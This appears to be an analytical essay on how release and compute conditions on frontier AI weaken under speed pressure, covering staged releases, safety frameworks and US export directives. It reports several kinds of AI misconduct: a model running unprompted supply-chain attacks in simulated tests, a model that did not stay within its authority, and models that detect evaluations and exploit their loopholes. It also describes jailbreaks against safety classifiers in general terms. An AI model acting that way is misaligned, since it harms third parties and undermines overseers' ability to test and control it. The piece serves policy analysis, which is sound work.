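# Conditions on AI releases and computing power under pressure for speed

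## What a condition is, and what counts as erosion

Conditions on AI releases and computing power are requirements that a company must meet before it may release an AI model, obtain the chips and data centres that train and run such models, or receive public money for them. Some must be met for as long as the company goes on doing these things. AI developers set conditions for themselves, and governments and funders set them for others. The people who set them usually want speed too. A developer has rivals and waiting customers, a government wants its industry to grow, and a funder wants construction finished by a certain date. Speed pressure is any such incentive to act sooner than a condition allows. Do conditions weaken under speed pressure, and when they don't, what keeps them in place?

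### Who sets conditions, who must meet them, who may lift them

Developers often set conditions through a staged release, in which they open a model to successively larger groups of users and run checks between stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Anthropic with Mythos. Staging is meant to let a developer watch for unexpected uses and study possible harms while it can still adjust its safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Many developers also publish a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards those capabilities require. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework may include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards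 are not ready.

One company can write a condition, have to meet it, and decide when it ends, as a recent case shows. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. It also set itself a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research later ones, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic decides when the training delay ends, using a test that an outsider could not apply: it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

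Governments mostly use compute conditions, which apply to buying, renting or getting funds for AI chips and data centres. A licence for selling chips to China is one example. President Biden's Executive Order 14141 of January 2025 set out others (Federal Register, 2025). It offered companies leases on federal land for large AI data centres. In return, a company had to secure enough new clean power to match the centre's use hour by hour, follow security standards for model weights (the numbers that make a trained model what it is), and sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute on evaluating the models at the site. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy were to write these terms into the leases, but only "as appropriate" and so far as they judged them consistent with national defence, national security or the public interest. A president could remove all these conditions by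 revoking the order. The order also called for speed, as the leases were to set a target of starting construction by 1 January 2026 and running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

President Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), is an example of a funder's condition. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to arrange loans, grants, tax incentives and other support for "Qualifying Projects". A data centre qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load, or if it protects national security. Any one of four cabinet secretaries can also designate a project as qualifying, even if it meets none of these criteria.

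Many commitments look like conditions but aren't. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists dates that the White House and six technology companies set in December 2026 under their accord on AI: hiring an external auditor by the end of the year and, as an aim, holding a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. These dates may well matter, but the accord is a promise to self-police, and a company that misses one does not lose any permission as a result.

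### Before the permission or after it

Lawyers distinguish conditions by when they apply. A condition precedent, in the dictionary entry that FindLaw's *Condition* reproduces, is one that somebody must fulfil before a right takes effect. A condition subsequent is, strictly, an event that ends or changes a right already in force. For permits and grants, it is handier to use the term for a duty the holder must meet after receiving the permission or money to keep it.

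Biden's order on data centres on federal land set requirements for both bidding and operation. Applicants had to submit a laboratory security plan with their bids if the secretaries agreed to require one. Clean power had to be in place once the data centre was running.

The timing of a condition changes who has to act. If a company has not yet met a condition precedent, the regulator can uphold it by doing nothing. Once permission has been granted, doing nothing favours the company. To enforce a condition subsequent, someone may have to take a lease away from a firm whose data centre is finished, staffed and full of customers, despite objections from everyone affected. Conditions subsequent are therefore likely to give way more easily. However, a regulator who insists on everything in advance faces all the pressure for speed before granting permission, and may learn less than one who lets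 the work start and monitors it.

### Erosion and warranted relaxation

Conditions are supposed to end at some point. A condition's lifting criterion is a test, written in advance, for when the condition may end. Warranted relaxation is the easing of a condition because its criterion has been met or because new evidence has shown the condition to be unnecessary. Erosion is the weakening of a condition when neither has happened, including when nobody wrote a criterion.

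Four questions sort one from the other:

1. Did anyone write a lifting criterion in advance?
2. Did the facts meet it?
3. Who decided to ease the condition?
4. What replaced it?

Trump revoked Order 14141 on 23 July 2025, a little over six months after Biden signed it. Its clauses on model weights and model evaluation set no test for when they might end, so ending them was the president's decision. Trump's replacement order has no terms on either subject. In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House explained the revocation by objecting to "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI is diversity, equity and inclusion), but the revocation also removed the security and evaluation terms.

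This counts as erosion under the definition because the condition was dropped without a test and without evidence that it had become unnecessary. The definition does not cover whether the condition was a good one in the first place. A new president may have good reasons to think hourly clean power is not worth the cost, and voters may have elected him to drop it.

Political scientists use the term "structured, focused comparison" for asking the same questions of every case. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) used this method on six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software to developers' voluntary commitments, and acknowledged that six cases can show a pattern but not what caused it. The same limit applies to the seven cases here, which are drawn from AI, medicines, aircraft and public funding.

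### Five forms of weakening

Outright repeal is only the most visible way to weaken a condition. Suppose a developer's framework forbids the release of any model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus until outside testers have approved the safeguards. The developer, or a government that had made the same rule, could weaken it like this:

1. Lifting: it strikes the rule out.
2. Postponing: the rule stays but starts to apply next year, after the model in question has shipped.
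3. Narrowing the trigger: "a novice" becomes "a novice without access to a laboratory", and fewer models fall under the rule.
4. Waiving in a single case: this model may go out unapproved, and the rule stands for the next one.
5. Not enforcing: the text stays exactly as it was, the model goes out unapproved, and nobody does anything about it.

Items further down the list are harder to observe, but even changes to a published text can be hard to spot. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared the commitments in twelve pairs of consecutive versions of frontier safety frameworks from seven developers. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared, or moved to another text or a non-binding one. For eight of the revisions, the developer had published an account of what it changed, but a reader could not fully identify 64% of the substantive changes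 from that account. The figure was 30% if mentioning the general class of commitment counted as identifying the change. On the stricter standard, a reader could not fully identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

One of those changes removed the number from a trigger. Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version had only "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". The change doesn't necessarily mean that the trigger has moved, but the company can now place it more or less where it likes.

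Zhu's 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers newly added, so it does not show that frameworks are shrinking. Language models did much of the coding, and no human independent of Zhu, the sole author, checked it. Developers may also have had good reason to weaken some of the 230 commitments, so a weakened commitment is not necessarily an eroded one. But outsiders cannot ask about the reason for a change they cannot find.

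### Why a sensible promise becomes sensible to break

The economists Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that erosion can happen without bad faith or short-sightedness.

A developer promises to hold back a model until outside testers have finished. When the developer makes the promise, holding back costs 10, for instance in lost sales, and averts an expected harm of 15. Keeping the promise is worth 5 more than releasing at once, so the promise is rational to make. Some months later, waiting customers have signed contracts and built products around the model, so holding back now costs 20, while the expected harm averted is still 15. Keeping the promise is now 5 worse than breaking it, and a developer who does what is best on the day will release the model.

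The cost doubled because customers expected the developer to give way and built around an early release, which made giving way the rational choice. They would not have done so if they had believed the promise. Kydland and Prescott give a similar example. A government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain, and announces that it will not pay for dams. People know that the government will protect the houses once they are there, so they build them, and army engineers later put up the dams.

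The general argument fits in two periods. Write π₁ and π₂ for policy now and later, x₁ and x₂ for what people do now and later, and S for the benefit to society. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on both π₁ and π₂, while x₂ depends on x₁ and on both policies. A policymaker who chooses π₂ when the time comes treats x₁ as settled and solves

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The best plan, drawn up at the start, has one more term on the left:

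(∂x₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

People anticipate later policy, so it affects their earlier behaviour. By period two that behaviour is in the past, and the effect drops out of the calculation. Unless the effect was zero, the policy that looks best in period two differs from the one that was best to plan. Economists call this time inconsistency. The argument does not require policymakers to be, in Kydland and Prescott's words, "stupid or evil".

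In the numbers above, a developer that cannot bind itself releases and ends at 0, while one that can ends at plus 5. Suppose a developer that breaks its promise must pay a penalty of 6 to someone who will collect it. Even with customers waiting, holding back (minus 5) is then better than releasing (minus 6). Customers can work this out, so they don't build around an early release. As a result, the loss from waiting stays at 10 and the developer never pays the penalty.

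The pull is probably stronger than this for a private company. Kydland and Prescott assumed a policymaker who counts everyone's gains and losses, but much of the harm from a bad release falls on strangers. If the developer counts only a third of the 15, it loses more than it gains by holding back from the first day, and it needs some other motive to do so, such as its reputation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that companies cannot credibly promise to keep up safety standards without outside enforcement, since shareholders will press them to cut corners. Outside enforcement can also lapse. The same work notes that a 2023 US order made companies share safety details about powerful models with the government, but this duty ended when the government changed.

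*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) argues that restraint need not collapse. It models two firms that each choose at every moment how fast to develop, from stopping entirely to full speed, while safety researchers try to keep up. In the pattern of play it analyses, the firm behind always races. The firm ahead races until it is a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then stops until safety research or the rival catches up. Stopping can benefit the leader because the rival also wants to avoid disaster, so the pause needs no enforcer. But two firms that are level pause only while they are not too far beyond what safety research can handle. Past that point, when a pause is most desirable, both race.

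Anthropic's delay is a small piece of evidence on the same side. The company announced it eleven days after its stock market debut, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays". Anthropic tightened its conditions under about as much pressure for speed as a company can face, though initially for only six weeks.

### The case for letting conditions change

People write conditions on new technology when they know least about it. A rule written in the first year reflects that year's guesses, and if it can't be changed, it can't take account of what people learn later. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm, but acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. A condition that outlives its reason may also have gained supporters who benefit from it. *Cooperating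 against Catastrophe* notes critics' worry that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in the lead.

Delay also harms people. Bengio and colleagues report useful applications of AI in healthcare, scientific research and education, and at least 700 million people using the leading systems every week. If a model would help doctors catch a disease earlier, the patients they miss during a six-month hold are as real as the victims of a reckless release, though much harder to identify. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that even in the essay announcing the delay, Amodei called a full stop to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states building it first.

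This is a strong case, but the worked example shows why it is hard to tell apart from an excuse. Suppose testing reveals that the expected harm is 5, not 15. The loss from waiting is still 10, so holding back is now 5 worse than releasing, and the developer should release. The result was also minus 5 when customers were waiting, and from outside the two releases look the same. The difference is that the estimate of harm fell in the warranted case, while the loss from waiting rose in the other. Even this difference doesn't reliably identify an excuse, because the loss from waiting might consist of missed diagnoses rather than missed sales, and then it should count.

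Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple, so that everybody notices a departure, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested a two-year delay before new monetary and fiscal rules take effect. *Rules vs. Discretion*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, explains that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, provided that it fixes them beforehand. A lifting criterion is a rule of this sort. It specifies in advance what evidence would end a condition, so that people don't end it out of impatience.

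It is unclear whether anyone can write a good criterion for AI. A criterion has to name a measurement, and Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before deployment has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer could therefore honestly meet its own criterion and still be wrong about its model.

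## Staged release of AI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, but never wrote down the conditions for moving to the next step. Other developers soon copied the method. By 2026 the leading models could find and exploit flaws in most of the world's software, paying customers were waiting for the models, and the US government had started to decide who could use them.

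### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages, which was enough for it to write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. The company announced the model on 14 February 2019 and published only the smallest version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including fake news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. OpenAI called the limited release an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, but did not promise to release anything more.

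In May, OpenAI published a second version and first described its approach as a "staged release". MIT Technology Review treated this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. However, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, by OpenAI's own researchers (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes a staged release from February onwards. The difference matters because a refusal with no end date had turned into a schedule, under which the next release goes ahead unless somebody objects.

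OpenAI measured the versions by their parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

| 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model might help people produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | The misuse risk was well below the full model's, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI and its partners had spent six months studying misuse and benefits |
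| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found it barely more convincing than the August version, and OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse |

By August, Cornell researchers had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Detectors identified generated text with accuracy in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9%. (A detector that errs 5% of the time on every kind of text would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts.) OpenAI said the results on readers made it more cautious, but it published the 774-million-parameter model anyway. It planned to release the last model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the August model changed its mind. This was the closest OpenAI came to a test, and the release would go ahead by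 default, without OpenAI having to show anything first.

When OpenAI released the final model in November, it reported that terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on their own texts) to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector still caught only about 95% of the full model's output. Readers rated that output 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the August model and 6.07 for the May one, and OpenAI counted the small rise since August in favour of release. But the rise between releases will always look small if the models are close enough in capability, and OpenAI had already made the larger increase in August.

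The better argument for release was that nobody seemed to be misusing the smaller models. OpenAI had monitored public forums where people discussed misuse, and Solaiman and colleagues report that these people showed little technical skill and shared no clearly malicious code, though they concede that states and sophisticated criminals could have worked unseen. Other developers were also catching up. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, students at Brown University had published a similar model, and by November others had released larger ones. Withholding a model prevents little harm once any determined person can get an equivalent, so replication was a valid reason to release GPT-2. But any developer in a race will give the same reason, and it holds only if the rival's model really is as capable.

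OpenAI chose the four research groups that studied the full GPT-2 model and negotiated terms with them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that testers in such arrangements may fear losing their early access if they report something unflattering. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. There was probably little commercial pressure on anyone to overlook problems with GPT-2. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) still described OpenAI as a non-profit when the last version came out on 5 November.

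### Mythos and Fable: from chosen partners to everyone in nine weeks

Anthropic started with a much narrower release on 7 April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair such flaws before equally capable models reached attackers, and the only safeguard that mattered at this stage was the limit on who could use the model.

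Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped to do so eventually with models of that class. It wrote that it would "need to make progress" on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would test these on a less capable model first. It did not say how much progress would be enough or who would judge it.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that seven weeks later, on 28 May, Anthropic announced it would bring models of this level to all customers within weeks, citing "swift progress" on stronger safeguards. Customers could now plan around a release, and in Kydland and Prescott's argument, such planning makes a sensible promise hard to keep. Outside testing was probably still going on. When the release came, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had been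 given only what Anthropic called a brief initial window.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and, for its existing partners, Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards off. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers flag requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a rival model. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers the flagged requests instead. Anthropic estimated that this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests.

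Anthropic argued for wider access on the grounds that these classifiers are hard to evade. People usually try to evade them with a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or arranging requests so that a safeguard fails. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, rather than exploiting a single gap. Anthropic ran a public bounty in which outsiders spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and the outside firms it engaged didn't find one for long tasks either. One of those firms sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. The UK institute, however, had already "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak. In Anthropic's most striking result, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but nobody in that test tried to evade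 them.

So people outside Anthropic, including people in two governments, did check the safeguards, and more thoroughly than anyone had checked GPT-2. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product, on the internal and external testing. But Anthropic alone decided that the results were good enough. Its account of the condition for release had also changed. In June it said it had hoped for a wide release once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", a tougher standard than the April wording about making progress. It would have been better to publish the June standard in April.

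Unusually, the push for speed led to broader safeguards. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad, so it diverted most questions on biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. A developer in a hurry can restrict what a model answers in order to offer it to more users. The problem comes after release, when every wrongly blocked customer is a reason to loosen the classifiers, which Anthropic promised to narrow as quickly as possible. The company can reset a classifier's threshold without changing its published policy, so outsiders may not notice.

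The partners' version has since grown into a standing scheme. On 6 October Anthropic opened three tiers of access for security professionals, who apply for reduced blocking on its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1. The tiers also cover "new models moving forward", so an applicant who passes the check is approved for later models before anyone knows what they can do. In April, by contrast, Anthropic had restricted one model because of what it could do.

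### The government steps in

On 2 June, a week before Fable's launch, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told federal agencies to set up a framework under which developers could voluntarily show the government powerful new models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes reports that lobbying had cut the period from 90 days. If so, pressure for speed weakened this condition before the order was signed. The order covers models that cross a classified threshold.

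The agencies had two months to build the framework, but the government acted before it was ready. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without an export licence. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

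The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to notify a single company that it needs a licence. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would require. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick relied on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations and on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. House members cited the same section in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). When Just Security analysed the order, the government had not published it, its reason or its legal basis. The text became public on 16 June because Bloomberg obtained it.

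Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick had extended laws on transferring technology to the mere use of it. A user who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, while the model stays on Anthropic's computers. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether the provider has then exported anything. Other departments did not formally review the decision, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the law required no such review, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

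### What the government and Anthropic disagreed about

According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Other companies had also warned officials. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that US officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications firm. CIA director John Ratcliffe later compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to "digital nuclear weapons".

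Anthropic replied the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Government, private and internal testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak. It argued that if one were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything new.

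A narrow jailbreak matters in itself only as far as it gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, and by Anthropic's account this one gave them nothing. But a safeguard that fails on one request within days of launch may well fail on others. Anthropic also said that hundreds of millions of people already had the model, and the government could reasonably have wanted to cut off access until it knew more. Anthropic was the only party to publish technical detail, but it also had a great deal of money at stake. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) notes that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing only weeks earlier.

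Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to the government doing so by a letter that gave no details, outside any statutory process with clear rules.

### Eighteen days

Lutnick eased the directive in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies on an attached list, including their foreign employees, because "appropriate safeguards" were in place. About 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier that month. He did not mention Fable 5, even though it is the version with more safeguards. The government may have trusted users it had vetted more than classifiers that Amazon's researchers had just bypassed.

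On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to general release the next day. According to eNCA's *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* (2026), he explained in a letter that he withdrew the controls because Anthropic had worked with the government to address the risks.

Officials privately told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once the government's security concerns had gone away, according to people familiar with the talks who spoke to Wingrove and Metz. This left the government to judge when the condition had been met. After the first easing, it was still unclear to outsiders what Anthropic had been required to do.

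During those 18 days, Anthropic tightened its classifiers and warned that they would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. The change is directly relevant to the method Amazon had found, which used an ordinary-looking coding request. Anthropic also offered the government wider early access to its models, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. It began drafting a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* explains that part of this work is to agree on what "universal jailbreak" means. Anthropic had released Fable on the basis that it had found no universal jailbreak,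 and the government had recalled it over a narrow one, but the industry had no standard definition of either term at the time.

The government also wanted speed. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass said officials had worked "in just two weeks" to keep America in the lead while protecting its security. The department was responsible for both aims and also judged whether the risk had fallen far enough.

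### GPT-5.6, one customer at a time

The government treated OpenAI's next model differently, getting involved before its launch. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's first easing, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had cleared. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, in practice, OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, though developers had seen the government take a rival's best product off the market two weeks earlier.

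The government asked for a stricter condition than OpenAI's own rules required, and OpenAI agreed to it. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cyber capability, and OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was below that level. In tests on the browsers Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but never produced a working one. OpenAI had also spent 700,000 hours of chip time attacking its own safeguards, and planned two more weeks of attacks by people.

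OpenAI agreed on the understanding that the arrangement wouldn't last. It said that such a process should not become the "long-term default" and that it expected general release in the coming weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company didn't consider the process quite optimal. General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began and about when testing was due to finish.

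### The case against an unwritten gate

Critics outside the companies mostly accepted that a government might need to restrict such models, but they objected to its doing so without clear rules. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Others pointed out that a company the government decided against had no criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal. The regime was a large shift in policy for the administration, which on its first day in office had scrapped a Biden-era requirement to share safety tests with the government as too burdensome.

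Chatham House objects above all to volatility. European officials negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days. If a ban on foreign access also shuts out foreign governments' AI safety institutes, fewer people can study the model, which leaves less evidence for making a good decision. Stopping a model just before release also doesn't slow the development of the next one.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by Louise Marie Hurel, asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse excluded parties have. She draws a comparison with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to models, but under published powers. She suspects that the 30 days in Trump's order may simply be "the period that proved negotiable", regardless of how long a proper cyber review needs. She also warns that without a common standard, each developer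 bargains alone with the government, and a company already in dispute with it can hardly refuse. Anthropic was in that position because the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk in March.

The government's approach has some advantages. Developers might use a published threshold to stay just beneath it, and Hurel accepts that some of this will be classified. An informal power also lets the government act quickly. The directive came three days after Fable's launch, and a statutory process with notice and appeal would probably have taken longer than the whole episode. But the need to impose a condition quickly doesn't justify being vague about what would end it, and Lutnick could have used the same letter to list what he wanted fixed.

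### Astra's restricted functions and a model that stayed in

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, did reach the Critical level. OpenAI had said in August that it could not rule this out, and it confirmed it on 1 September, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) records. It still released the model, in two versions. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The version that began to reach other customers on 3 September refuses advanced cyber requests.

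Later testing supported the restriction. The UK institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, with the model's cyber classifiers turned off. In 29.2% of runs, without being asked, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Like Anthropic, OpenAI planned to loosen its restriction. At launch, it said it intended to widen access to Astra's cyber functions and introduce less restrictive safeguards through a programme named Daybreak.

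A few weeks later OpenAI shelved a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company did so because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. This decision and Anthropic's pause in general releases that November show that developers sometimes stop despite commercial pressure. OpenAI stopped before anyone outside the company had the model, which is the only point at which stopping is easy.

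### Why nobody can recall published weights

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in one evening because every request to Fable passes through computers that Anthropic controls or has a contract for. The same arrangement lets a developer add a classifier, ban a user or hand a question to a weaker model. With GPT-2, OpenAI published the weights, so anyone who downloaded them could run the model on their own machine, copy it and pass it on.

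A developer can delete its own download page, and a government can forbid further distribution, but neither can remove every copy already downloaded. OpenAI could have cancelled the November release of GPT-2, for example, but it could not have recalled the version it released in August. Classifiers that run alongside a model don't help, since whoever holds the weights can leave them out. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps only a little, because the holder can train it further, as the Middlebury researchers did with GPT-2. For published weights, then, every condition that matters has to be a condition precedent, one that must be met before release.

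A developer can also lose control of a release before it has decided anything. In 2022, Stability AI meant to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, first as a service on its own computers and later as weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the service opened. It also estimates that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. All the other conditions on a release therefore depend on keeping the weights secure.

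In December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for publishing its models' weights, set conditions under which it would withhold them. A company that publishes weights can control access to a model only when it decides whether to publish.

### The four questions

| Restriction | Lifting criterion written in advance? | Did the facts meet it? | Who eased it? | What replaced it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
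| GPT-2's larger versions | No, only findings that might stop the last step | Doesn't apply | OpenAI | Nothing |
| Mythos-class models for partners only | "Progress" on safeguards, with no measure | Yes, but almost any progress would have | Anthropic | Classifiers, a weaker stand-in model, 30-day data retention |
| Export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not in public | The government thought so | Commerce Secretary | Stricter classifiers, more early access for the government |
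| GPT-5.6 for cleared customers only | Not in public | Outsiders can't tell | OpenAI, working with the government | OpenAI's own safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions | Not in public | Doesn't apply, as the restriction stood at launch | Nobody, at launch | Doesn't apply |

OpenAI was narrowly justified in relaxing its restrictions on GPT-2. It had wanted to give others time to prepare, and they got nine months. By then other groups had replicated the model, so further delay would have protected little. The weakness in the decision is that OpenAI would have released the model on much the same evidence however well detectors of machine-generated text worked.

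The release of Fable 5 is harder to judge. Anthropic's criterion was so loose that the company could hardly have failed it, but Anthropic did restrict what the model would answer instead of who could use it, and outsiders tested that restriction hard. The order of events counts against the release. Anthropic set a public timetable, then launched the model while the UK institute was making progress against its safeguards, and three days later the government had a jailbreak. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak was trivial, the release was justified and at worst a few weeks early.

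Whether lifting the directive was warranted depends on facts that only the government and Anthropic know. If the jailbreak was trivial, the government never needed the directive, and lifting it was warranted for a reason Lutnick didn't give. If the jailbreak was serious, lifting the directive was warranted only if the new classifiers stopped that jailbreak and others like it. Either way, the government gained earlier access to Anthropic's models. Because the directive ended in a bargain, its lifting is hard to class as erosion, even though nobody wrote down the terms first.

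GPT-5.6 is the hardest release to judge because its restriction had an expected end from the start. OpenAI may have finished its tests during the 13 days and found no problems, which would have been a good reason to open the model to everyone. Or it may have done so because the period it had promised customers was over. One published sentence about what the tests had to show would have let readers tell which explanation was right.

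## Developers' promises to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It also said when a pause would end. GPT-5.6 was released almost three years later without a statement of this kind. Other developers followed Anthropic with their own promises. By the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their promises. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work in the months that followed.

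### How Anthropic's promise changed

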